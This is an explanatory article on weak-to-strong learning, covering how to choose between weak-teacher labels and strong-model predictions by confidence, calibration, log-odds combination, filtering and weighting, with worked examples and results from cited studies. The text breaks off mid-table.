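# Combining weak-model labels with strong-model predictions: selection by confidence and its limits

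## Two imperfect labels for the same example

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable model, the strong student, on labels from a less capable source, the weak teacher. The teacher may be a smaller model or a person who lacks the time or knowledge to answer reliably, and the student learns from all of its labels, including the wrong ones. The student usually has some ability at the task already, so it can also produce its own labels. Each training example then has two candidate labels, either of which may be wrong, and whoever runs the training has to pick one, blend them, or drop the example. They must decide without the correct label, called the ground truth, which is unavailable in the cases where weak-to-strong learning is needed.

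*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gave the problem its current form. Developers steer language models largely through human ratings of their output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. A future model might write a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow, which would make the ratings unreliable. Nobody can test that situation directly yet, so Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human raters.

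Burns and colleagues' experiment took three training runs. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth (fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text). This model, the weak teacher, labeled examples it had not seen. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good labels. For the language tasks, they split each dataset into one half for training the teacher and one for the teacher to label, and kept related questions in the same half. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using ground truth to train the teacher and the ceiling model and to score everything at the end. The student's training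 data, and the validation data used to decide when to stop its training, had only weak labels.

"Weak" refers to a model's capacity. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on the same problem, defines teacher and student by model size before any training on the task. A small model that has trained on ground truth can outperform a large one that has not. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the strong models started at an average accuracy of 75.1% across 15 language tasks and 12 model pairs, while their weak teachers averaged 79.2%. The teacher can also be a person. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used both language models that simulate unreliable supervision and humans under time pressure.

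The analogy may be limited, and Burns and colleagues name two gaps. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so it may copy human errors more readily than a large model copies a small model's errors. Second, the large models in these experiments had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in their pretraining text, which makes their ability easier to bring out. Both gaps would make the experimental results look better than results with a real superhuman model. Even so, the field began with the basic observation that students tend to outperform the teachers who labeled their data.

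### Labels, confidence and calibration

A weak label can be soft, meaning a set of probabilities such as 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", or hard, meaning just the class, "yes". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks, but for chess puzzles they used only the move that the weak model rated most likely.

Confidence is the probability that a source assigns to its own answer. With a soft label of 0.2 for "yes", the answer is "no" and the confidence is 0.8. On a yes/no task, confidence is always at least one half. A hard label includes no confidence, so ranking hard labels by reliability requires a substitute score.

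The usefulness of confidence depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A calibrated source is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. A teacher that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help separate good labels from bad ones. A source can also be calibrated over a whole dataset but not on a part of it, such as the examples on which two sources disagree. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well-calibrated, but checking this for a new task would require the ground truth that is missing.

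### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for a weak-to-strong method is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (strong ceiling − teacher accuracy)

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one case from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), the teacher was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the student was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B. The task was to judge whether answers to science questions were correct. The teacher reached 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 0.46.

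PGR can be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Lang and colleagues added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. The student scored 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%. With a ceiling of 89.9%, the PGR was −0.11.

Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better teacher on the science questions, the teacher scored 83.8% and the student 88.1%. The PGR was 0.45, nearly the same as before, but the student's improvement over its teacher was about a third as large in points. The ratio loses its meaning when the gap is very small. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its comparisons because the teacher, student and ceiling model were all close to perfect on them.

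PGR also depends on the task as much as on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for better training methods. The best method the agents found reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of preferences between chat responses, where human researchers had reached 0.23 with existing methods. The same method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research.

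### Where the strong model's own answer comes from

A strong prediction is the strong model's answer to an example, obtained without that example's ground truth. The three common ways to get one differ in how much the weak teacher influences the answer.

Prompting the strong model without training it is the least compute-intensive way to get its label. The prompt describes the task and asks for a 1 if the proposed answer is correct and a 0 if not, and the probabilities the model assigns to the two replies also provide a confidence. Weak labels have not influenced the model's answers, which is an advantage, although two models that learned from similar text may still make similar mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly on seven language tasks at most model sizes but improved steeply for the largest models. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest models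 came close to fine-tuned ones on many tasks, but those solutions were ground truth, and results were worse with weak labels in their place. On chess puzzles, training on labels from much weaker teachers sometimes left a student worse than a model of the same size that had only been prompted. Wen and colleagues report that their model, when prompted, was much weaker on code than on mathematics, and a method that relied heavily on this prompted ability still worked on mathematics but failed on code.

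A second way is to use the student's own predictions during training. The partly trained student assigns a probability to each example, which can serve as a second label next to the teacher's. Burns and colleagues do this continuously, after rounding the probabilities to yes or no. One of the methods from Wen and colleagues does it between rounds of training, using the student's predictions to recompute the labels before training again. These predictions suit the task better than those from raw prompting, but they change during training and move closer to the teacher's labels. On OpenAI's data for training reward models (models that predict which of two responses a person will prefer), Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker teachers improved at first, then lost accuracy before finishing one pass through the data, because they had begun to learn the teacher's errors. A prediction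 from late in training may therefore partly repeat the weak label it is supposed to check.

Held-out folds deal with the most direct form of that echo. The weakly labeled data is split into parts, and the strong model trains on all but one, then predicts labels for the part left out. This is repeated until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. The technique is older than weak-to-strong research. Northcutt and colleagues used four folds in *Confident Learning* (2019), a method for finding wrong labels in datasets. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) points out that the predicted probabilities would be over-confident without the folds. Folds are unnecessary when the suspect labels lie outside the training data. For example, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-image dataset, checked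 only test labels, using models trained on the separate training split.

Splitting the data into folds cannot remove a teacher's systematic errors. If a teacher marks long answers as correct regardless of their content, the labels in the other folds contain the same bias, and a strong model trained on them may well repeat it on the held-out examples with high confidence.

### A thousand yes/no items

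An invented case makes the stakes of choosing concrete. Take 1,000 yes/no items, each with a weak label and a strong prediction, and suppose that someone with access to the ground truth has sorted them:

| Which source is right | Items | Same answer from both? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 620 | Yes |
| Only the weak teacher | 80 | No |
| Only the strong model | 180 | No |
| Neither | 120 | Yes |

The weak teacher labels 620 + 80 = 700 items correctly (70%), and the strong model labels 620 + 180 = 800 correctly (80%). A perfect selector, which picks the correct label whenever at least one source is right, would get 620 + 80 + 180 = 880 correct (88%).

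A rule that chooses between the two labels cannot label the remaining 120 examples correctly, because both sources are wrong on them. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer, so these examples look exactly like the 620 on which both sources are right. The sources agree on all 740 of these examples, so the rule returns the same answer whichever source it picks. Averaging does not help either, because if both sources put the probability of "yes" above one half, so does any weighted average of the two. The choice can change a label only on the 80 + 180 = 260 examples where the sources disagree.

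The possible gain from choosing between the two labels depends on how often both sources are wrong on the same item. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the items, and a perfect selector would reach 94% accuracy. In the invented case, both are wrong on 12% of the items.

Real models show a similar pattern. Goel and colleagues sorted their test items into the same four groups, using a strong model trained on ground truth. The strong model was right on 86.3% of items, the weak teacher on 79.2%, and at least one of them on 89.2%. So only the strong model was right on 10.0% of items, and only the teacher on 2.9%. The teacher's labels therefore had something to add even to a strong model at its ceiling, which means a PGR of 1 is not a hard upper limit. But that contribution was small, and it was mixed in with more than three times as many items on which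 only the teacher was wrong.

That mixture is what makes selection hard. Say that the default is to use the strong prediction, which gives 800 correct labels, and that some selection rule switches to the weak label on 60 of the 260 disagreement examples. It is right to do so on x of them. Each good switch repairs an error and each bad switch creates one, so the number of correct labels becomes

800 + x − (60 − x) = 740 + 2x

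and the accuracy is (740 + 2x)/1,000. The rule breaks even at x = 30. With 40 good switches it reaches 82%, and with 60 it reaches 86%. With 20 it falls to 78%, and it would have been better to leave the weak labels alone. The same holds for any number of switches: more than half of them have to be right.

Half is a demanding threshold because the weak label is correct on only 80 of the 260 disagreement examples (31%). A rule that picked its 60 switches at random would get about 18 right and lower accuracy from 80% to about 77.7%. To be useful, a rule has to find a subset of the disagreements where the weak teacher's success rate is well above 31%. Starting from the weak labels is much easier, because switching to the strong prediction on every disagreement is right 69% of the time and raises accuracy from 70% to 80% without any selection. This assumes that one knows which source is better.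 In the averages from Goel and colleagues, the weak teacher was ahead of the untrained strong model, so either source can be the safe default.

These figures measure label accuracy, which can differ from the accuracy of a student trained on those labels. A student may ignore random errors and learn systematic ones, so two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce students of different quality. Label accuracy is still the natural place to start because a selection rule affects it directly.

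The arithmetic doesn't show which of the two sources is right on a given example where they disagree, or how anyone could tell without the ground truth.

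## When taking the more confident answer is the right rule

A simple way to settle a disagreement between two sources is to use the label from the more confident one. On a task with two classes, no other rule based on the same two confidences does better if the classes are equally common, both sources are calibrated, and the sources are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that, given the true label, one source's answer carries no information about the other's. Two graders meet this condition if each makes mistakes at random, but not if they learned from the same faulty textbook.

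### Adding the log-odds

For two classes, A and B, the odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so a probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, and 0.75 to odds of 3. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are positive when A is more likely, negative when B is more likely, and zero when the two are equally likely.

Bayes' theorem starts from the prior odds, the ratio of As to Bs in the data, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. A source's likelihood ratio compares how often it gives a particular output when the truth is A with how often it gives that output when the truth is B. Conditional independence is what allows the two sources' ratios to be multiplied together. With equal priors, the prior odds are 1 and a calibrated source's odds are the same as its likelihood ratio, so

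odds of A given both = weak odds of A × strong odds of A

or, after taking logarithms,

log-odds of A given both = weak log-odds + strong log-odds

When the two sources disagree on an example, their terms have opposite signs, and the sum takes the sign of the term with the larger magnitude. That term comes from the more confident source, so we should take that source's answer.

Suppose the weak label is A with confidence 0.90 and the strong prediction is B with confidence 0.75. The weak odds of A are 9 and the strong odds of A are 1/3. Their product is 3, so A has a posterior probability of 0.75, and choosing the weak label is correct three times in four. (The match with the strong model's confidence in B is a coincidence.)

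That result depends on the 0.90 being accurate. If the teacher is overconfident and the answers it gives with 0.90 confidence are right only 65% of the time, the actual odds that it is right are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The product drops to 0.62, the probability of A falls to about 0.38, and B becomes the better choice.

The posterior also shows how likely the chosen answer is to be right. With confidences of 0.90 for A and 0.88 for B, the rule still picks A, but A is right only 55% of the time. On a two-class task, averaging the two probabilities always picks the same class as summing the log-odds, but it gives a different probability. In the first example, the average puts A at 0.575 instead of 0.75. This difference matters if the result is used as a soft label or, as in a product loss, a training target.

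With three or more classes, the best label can be one that neither model ranked first. Suppose the weak model's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the strong model's are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. With equal priors, multiplying them class by class and rescaling gives B a probability of 74%.

### When one class is more common

A calibrated confidence already reflects how common each class is. Adding two of them therefore counts the base rate twice, and the correction is to subtract it once:

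log-odds of A given both = weak log-odds + strong log-odds − prior log-odds

If 80% of the items are A, the prior odds of A are 4. The odds in the running example become 9 × 1/3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which gives A a probability of 0.43, so the less confident source's answer, B, is more likely. This is because the weak teacher's 0.90 for A is only slightly above the base rate of 0.80, while the strong model's 0.75 for B is far above B's base rate of 0.20.

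Balanced data makes the correction unnecessary. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a balanced yes/no version of a science-question dataset. Its method is Bayesian in a different sense, because it fits a distribution to the labels of several weak models and adds the student's predicted class with a separate weight.

### Hard labels and the confusion matrix

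People usually give an answer without a probability. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) replaces the missing probability with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a labeler gives each answer for each true class.

Suppose a weak teacher answers A for 80% of true As and 30% of true Bs. An answer of A multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so the strong model overrules it only if its confidence in B is above 0.73. An answer of B is stronger evidence because the teacher gives it for 70% of true Bs and only 20% of true As, a ratio of 3.5, so the strong model overrules it only if its confidence in A is above 0.78. This version of the rule needs no correction for unequal priors, because the strong model's probability already includes the base rate and the teacher's rates do not.

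Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on images. In one case, a person labeled a distorted photo of a bear as a dog. An image classifier gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration lowered to 0.78 and the person's answer lowered to 0.74, so the combined label was still correct. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small images in ten classes, the error rate was 4.62% for the human labels, 6.10% for one classifier, and 2.85% for the combination.

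Most of that gain came from the classifier's confidence on individual images. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the classifier's hard labels, with a second confusion matrix for its errors, the combination had an error rate of 4.71%, no better than the human alone. Class-level error rates don't distinguish an easy image from a hard one. Both the matrix and the calibration step normally require some ground truth, though ten labeled examples were enough for a useful combination. Kerrigan and colleagues give a way to estimate both without ground truth.

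To isolate the effect of calibration, they also made a classifier more or less confident without changing its answers. As it became overconfident, the combination's error rate moved toward the classifier's, because the human label could rarely change the result, and as it became underconfident, the error rate moved toward the human's. The calibrated version gave a lower error rate than either.

### What shared information does to the rule

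Calibration is not enough to justify taking the more confident answer if the two sources draw on the same information. Suppose the strong model has all the information behind the weak label, and more. In an invented example, the weak teacher labels 1,000 items A with confidence 0.90, and 900 of them are A. The strong model also predicts A on 920 of the 1,000 and is right on 880. On the other 80 it predicts B with confidence 0.75 and is right on 60.

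Both sources are calibrated here, yet the more confident one is wrong on 60 of the 80 disagreements. The best available posterior is the strong model's own, and the weak label adds no information to it. The weak label is correct on 20 of the 80, but there is no way to tell which 20 from the two sources' outputs.

Many real pairs probably fall between independence and this nested case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, describe each source as giving every class a noisy score, and allow the noise in the two sources to be correlated. For two equally common classes, their model implies that the ideal rule still adds log-odds, but with a weight on each:

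log-odds of A given both = [(1 − ρ/k) × weak log-odds + (1 − ρk) × strong log-odds] / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation, and k is the weak source's ability to separate the classes divided by the strong source's. In the example of a thousand yes/no items, where the teacher is 70% accurate and the strong model is 80% accurate, k is about 0.62. The table applies the formula to the running example, with the weak label A at 0.90 and the strong prediction B at 0.75.

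| Correlation | Weight on weak log-odds | Weight on strong log-odds | Probability of A | Accuracy of the ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 83.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 82.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 80.7% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 80.0% |

With no correlation, the formula reduces to the plain sum. When the correlation reaches k, which is the nested case, the weak label gets no weight. The plain sum would give A a probability of 0.75 in every row, because it counts the shared evidence twice. At a correlation of only 0.4, the two labels are almost tied, and even an ideal combination improves on the strong model by less than one point.

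Steyvers and colleagues estimated these correlations from 28,997 judgments by 145 people and the outputs of five image classifiers, all on distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two classifiers. A person paired with a classifier did better than both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when the person and the classifier had fairly similar accuracy. If two language models are as correlated as two image classifiers, a teacher with 70% accuracy can add almost nothing to a strong model with 80% accuracy. The correlation would have to be measured for each pair of models, and a human teacher may well add more than a small model with the same accuracy.

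Kerrigan and colleagues' formula assumes that the two sources' answers are conditionally independent. They checked how far their data departed from this assumption using conditional mutual information, which is zero when the assumption holds. It was 0.03 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On the distorted photographs, with one type of classifier, it rose from 0.12 to 0.31 as the distortion increased. At the lowest distortion, adding the human label reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.2 to 4.0 points. At the highest, it increased the gap from 7.3 to 8.5 points, although the error rate fell from 22.1% to 19.6%. Combining two sources can therefore improve the labels while making the confidence attached to them less reliable. Double counting would produce this pattern, but Kerrigan and colleagues don't test that explanation.

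With some ground truth, one can learn the weights instead of assuming them. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this with logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum. The task was to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results. Human experts were slightly less accurate than each of three Llama 2 language models, but adding a human improved every team of models. Humans and models found different items difficult, and both were more accurate when more confident. When Yáñez and colleagues discarded the confidences, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. On distorted photographs, discarding confidence did not hurt the human–machine teams. The classifiers there gave high scores to nearly everything, so their confidence carried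 little information.

### Two people and one question

In the psychology paper *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested the simple rule on pairs of people, using the answers of 38 students who had worked alone. In each of 256 trials, a student saw two brief displays, chose the one with an odd item, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that all students had the same average and spread, paired students of similar accuracy, and took the pair's more confident answer on every trial.

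These combined answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair and 66.98% for the other. The rule beat the better member in 18 of 19 pairs. According to Koriat's supplementary data, partners disagreed on an average of about 99 trials. The scores imply that the more confident partner was right on about 56% of those, slightly above the break-even point of one half. The gain was similar on questions about which of two European countries is larger, from 78.4% to 81.4%.

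Koriat then turned to comparisons of lines and shapes that included many misleading items. On items that most people got right, the rule raised accuracy from the better partner's 82.48% to 85.87%. On items that most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.60% to 19.87%, and taking the *less* confident answer would have given 31.89%. In Koriat's example, the more confident of two people is probably right when they disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong when they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

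Koriat's explanation is that people draw clues from a shared pool of knowledge and feel confident when those clues support the same answer. Their confidence therefore tracks how popular an answer is, and it tracks correctness only where the popular answer is correct. This can happen without partners influencing each other. In the study of lines and shapes, the correlation between two partners' decisions was 0.02.

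*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), a follow-up with real pairs, found that discussion raised accuracy further where most people were right and lowered it further where most were wrong. On those misleading items, partners also became more confident in their mistakes. Trouche and colleagues argued in 2014 that good arguments can outweigh confidence on reasoning problems. Koriat accepts that they sometimes do, but his tasks gave people little opportunity to prove an answer to each other.

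The pairs in the 2012 studies were also well matched, whereas a weak teacher and a strong student may differ greatly in accuracy. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) applied the rule to 29 pairs without matching them. The rule beat the better partner when the other partner's sensitivity (how well someone detects the target) was more than about 60% of the better partner's, and did worse below that level. Rescaling confidence helped similar pairs a little and hurt dissimilar ones, probably because it removes a real difference in how often each person is right. Forcing two models' confidence scores to have the same average carries the same risk.

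In The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cue could reveal in advance which questions mislead the crowd. Without one, someone applying the rule to new questions doesn't know whether it will help.

### Checking the conditions

With ground truth for a sample of examples, each of the three conditions becomes a prediction that can fail.

1. Equal priors: about half of the true labels are A. If not, the correction is to subtract the prior log-odds.
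2. Calibration: both sources' accuracy matches their confidence at every level. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the gap between a student's calibration error and its teacher's is limited by how much their predictions differ. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will therefore be badly calibrated too. In their experiments with small language models, larger students also tended to have larger calibration errors.
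3. Conditional independence: among examples whose true label is A, the strong model's probabilities look the same whether the weak label is right or wrong. The same holds for B. If the strong model is less sure of the truth where the weak teacher errs, the two share some of their difficulties.

One can also test the rule directly by collecting disagreements with roughly the same pair of confidences, such as 0.90 for the weak label and 0.75 for the strong prediction, and counting how often the weak label is right. For that pair, it should be right about 75% of the time if all three conditions hold. In the invented nested case, it was right 25% of the time.

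## Keeping only the weak labels that look reliable

Taking the more confident answer requires a confidence from each source and some idea of how their errors are related. A simpler approach is to set the strong prediction aside and decide which weak labels are good enough to train on. The weak teacher labels every example, and some rule gives each label a reliability score. The developer then either keeps only the highest-scoring labels or keeps them all and gives higher-scoring ones more weight. The strong student trains on the result. The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

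A filter can only keep or discard labels, not correct them. In the example of a thousand yes/no items, the weak teacher labels 700 correctly. Suppose a filter keeps 400 of its labels, and 340 of those are correct. Purity, the share of kept labels that are correct, rises from 70% to 85%, but the filter discards 360 correct labels to remove 240 wrong ones.

### When fewer, cleaner labels are worth it

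Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, give a formula for this trade. They studied labels that come from hand-written rules, such as "a review containing the word 'good' is positive." They prove an upper limit on how much worse a model trained on such labels can be than the best model of its type. For two equally common classes with the same error rate in each, the limit is roughly proportional to

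1 / [(1 − 2e) × √m]

where e is the share of wrong labels and m is the number of labels. At e = 0.5 the labels are no better than coin flips, and the limit is infinite. Because m is under a square root, a filter that doubles 1 − 2e breaks even if it keeps a quarter of the data. Going from 70% to 90% accuracy does exactly that, since 1 − 2e rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

The table uses the formula to work out how pure the kept labels must be to match training on everything.

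| Accuracy of all labels | Keep 50% | Keep 20% | Keep 10% | Keep 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% | impossible | impossible |
| 80% | 92% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 90% | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means that even if every remaining label were correct, that would not make up for the lost examples. Harsh filtering therefore makes sense only when the labels are bad to begin with.

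Burns and colleagues found much the same thing in 2023 when they trained the strong student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The pattern held for both language tasks and chess puzzles, even though the labels were typically well-calibrated. These were preliminary experiments with little tuning, and the match with the table may be partly luck. The formula describes a worst case, and a large pretrained model may need far fewer examples than it implies.

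### The drift toward easy examples

The formula also assumes that, within each class, the teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's input. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag give the example of labels taken from a radiologist's notes, with a student that is given only the X-ray. In most weak-to-strong experiments, though, the teacher and the student read the same text, and the teacher is most confident on the easy examples. Filtering by confidence therefore changes which kinds of examples the student is trained on, as well as how many.

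Burns and colleagues separated the effect of training only on easy examples from the effect of label errors by using ground-truth labels. Their chess puzzles had difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. Across all puzzles, models trained on easy ones did better than models that had only been prompted. On the hardest puzzles, they did about the same or slightly worse.

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. They kept the training sets the same size and gradually included harder examples. Every label was correct, yet accuracy generally rose, so a correctly labeled set of easy examples can still be worse for training than a mix of easy and hard ones. However, large models trained on easy examples often performed well, and when GPT-4 rated the difficulty instead, training on the easiest 30%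 or 50% gave very good results.

### Comparing a label with its neighbors

The teacher's confidence is not the only possible score. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag used the cut statistic, an older method for finding mislabeled data, which compares each label with the labels of similar examples. It works as follows:

1. A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers, its representation, so that similar examples are close together.
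2. Each example is linked to its 20 nearest neighbors, and closer neighbors get more weight.
3. A link is "cut" if the examples at its two ends have different weak labels. The method adds up the weights of each example's cut links.
4. It compares this total with the total expected if labels were handed out at random, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The lowest scores mark the labels that agree best with their surroundings.

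If an example has 20 equally close neighbors and half the labels in the dataset are positive, random labels would cut 10 links on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If only 2 links are cut, the score is (2 − 10)/2.2, or about −3.6, and the label is probably worth keeping. If 15 are cut, the score is about +2.2, and the label looks suspicious.

On Yelp reviews, this ranking selected more accurate labels than a ranking by confidence for all five methods that Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag used to combine their rules. Across seven text datasets, filtering improved the final model in 61 of 70 comparisons, by an average of 3.65 points. In the best case, accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. The researchers chose the share of labels to keep using ground truth, and "keep everything" was one of the options, so the comparison favors filtering somewhat. When they instead kept 60% of the labels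 in every comparison, the median gain was 1.7 points.

The results depend heavily on the representation. On film reviews, taking the representation from a model that had already learned sentiment from another dataset raised the final accuracy from 81.9% to 87.2%. In weak-to-strong learning, the representation could come from the strong model, which would bring some of that model's knowledge into the filter without using its predictions. But the cut statistic can only detect labels that differ from those of neighboring examples, so it misses systematic errors shared by similar examples.

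Discarding an example with a suspicious label is safer than replacing the label with the majority label of its neighbors, which largely failed in the 2022 experiments. Near the boundary between two classes, most of the weak labels may be wrong, and a majority vote then spreads the error.

### Returning to the discarded questions

Relabeling is more likely to work if a better model provides the new labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) filter the teacher's answers, then have the student answer the questions that the filter removed.

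The confidence score is self-consistency, the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. The weak teacher solves each math problem ten times, writing out its reasoning. If eight attempts give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. In the first stage, the strong model trains on the questions whose confidence is above a threshold, usually between 60% and 80%. In the second stage, this student attempts each discarded question ten times, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the student's consistent answers together with the first-stage data.

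| Strong model and test | All weak labels | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, grade-school math (GSM8K) | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Deepseek 67B, grade-school math (GSM8K) | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Deepseek 67B, competition math (MATH) | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage. For Llama on grade-school math, PGR rises from 0.07 to 0.99 and then to 1.21. These figures make the effect look larger than it is, because the reported scores imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between the teacher and the ceiling model.

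Shi and colleagues also show that a strict filter tends to remove harder questions. On MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, raising the threshold reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the threshold rose, the labels kept getting more accurate, but the student's performance improved and then declined.

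The Llama teacher was about 75% accurate on grade-school math, within the range where confidence thresholding had stopped helping in the 2023 experiments. Two differences may explain why filtering worked here. Shi and colleagues didn't keep only the top 5% to 20% of examples. Also, when a problem has many possible answers, independent mistakes rarely produce the same one, so repeated agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct than it would be on a yes/no question.

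### Weighting instead of discarding

A threshold treats a label just above it as fully reliable and a label just below it as worthless. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) replaces the threshold with a gradual weight. Its method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, applies to data in which each example is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the better one.

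The weak teacher is a small language model with 125 million or 500 million parameters. It first trains on human preferences for 30% of the data, then gives a score to each response in the remaining 70%. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one, and the example gets the weight

weight = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts that difference into a probability. If the teacher gives its preferred response a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0. At 0.75 the weight is 0.5, and at 0.95 it is 0.9. During training, the weight multiplies the example's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

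Weighting a hard label by its confidence is close to what a soft label already does. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preferences, the student starts with no preference beyond that of its original version. At that point, a soft label of 0.75 pulls the student toward the preferred response exactly as strongly as a hard label with a weight of 0.5. Later, the soft label stops pulling once the student's probability reaches 0.75, while the weighted hard label continues. The soft labels that Burns and colleagues used for language tasks may therefore have left less for a filter to improve. This can't fully explain their result, though, because they saw the same pattern on chess puzzles with hard labels.

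Afzali and colleagues compared weighting with filters that kept the most confident 30% or 40% of examples. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the student's response higher after preference training than before. Averaged over two pairs of models and three datasets, this rate was 72.3% for weighting, 68.5% for the 30% filter and 67.5% for the 40% filter. The best threshold also varied between datasets, which makes it hard to tune without ground truth.

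They also report that in seven of eight comparisons, students trained this way, with human labels for 30% of the data, beat students trained on human labels for all of it. The averages were 68.8% against 66.4% for a student with 1.3 billion parameters, and 70.6% against 65.1% for one with 7 billion. This is surprising because the teachers agreed with the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. Human preferences are noisy, and confidence weighting may remove some of that noise. But the judge is also a model, and each result comes from a single run.

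The comparison with an earlier method by Tao and Li, which uses a weak model's labels without weights, is harder to interpret because that method also trains its teacher differently. Its labels agreed with humans only about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the new teachers, so some of the improvement could come from better labels instead of the weights. Afzali and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, which kept the teacher the same and changed only the weighting formula. When they used weights between 0.5 and 1, so that even a coin-flip label counted half as much as a certain one, the average score fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

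Confidence seems to have been useful here partly because the labels were poor, as in the 2023 experiments. The benefit also shrank for larger student models. On one dataset of conversations, the new method beat Tao and Li's by 7.5 points for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, but fell 0.8 points behind it for a student with 14 billion. This is discouraging for weak-to-strong learning, which aims to supervise ever larger students.

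### Learning when to trust the teacher

*Trust Functions* replaces the teacher's stated confidence with a score learned from its internal activity. For each token (word or word fragment), every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A small neural network, the trust function, takes the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained on questions with known answers, so the method needs some ground truth, but not for the student's training questions.

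In the main experiment, the researchers trained the trust function on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, then applied it without further training to weak labels for five other multiple-choice datasets on science and social situations. The student trained on the labels with the highest scores. The researchers kept as many labels as the teacher had gotten right, up to 2,000. Counting the correct labels requires ground truth that a real user wouldn't have, but the comparison is fair because every method got the same number of examples.

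The table gives the student's average accuracy for two teacher–student pairs. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Training data for the student | OLMo2-1B teaching OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B teaching Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
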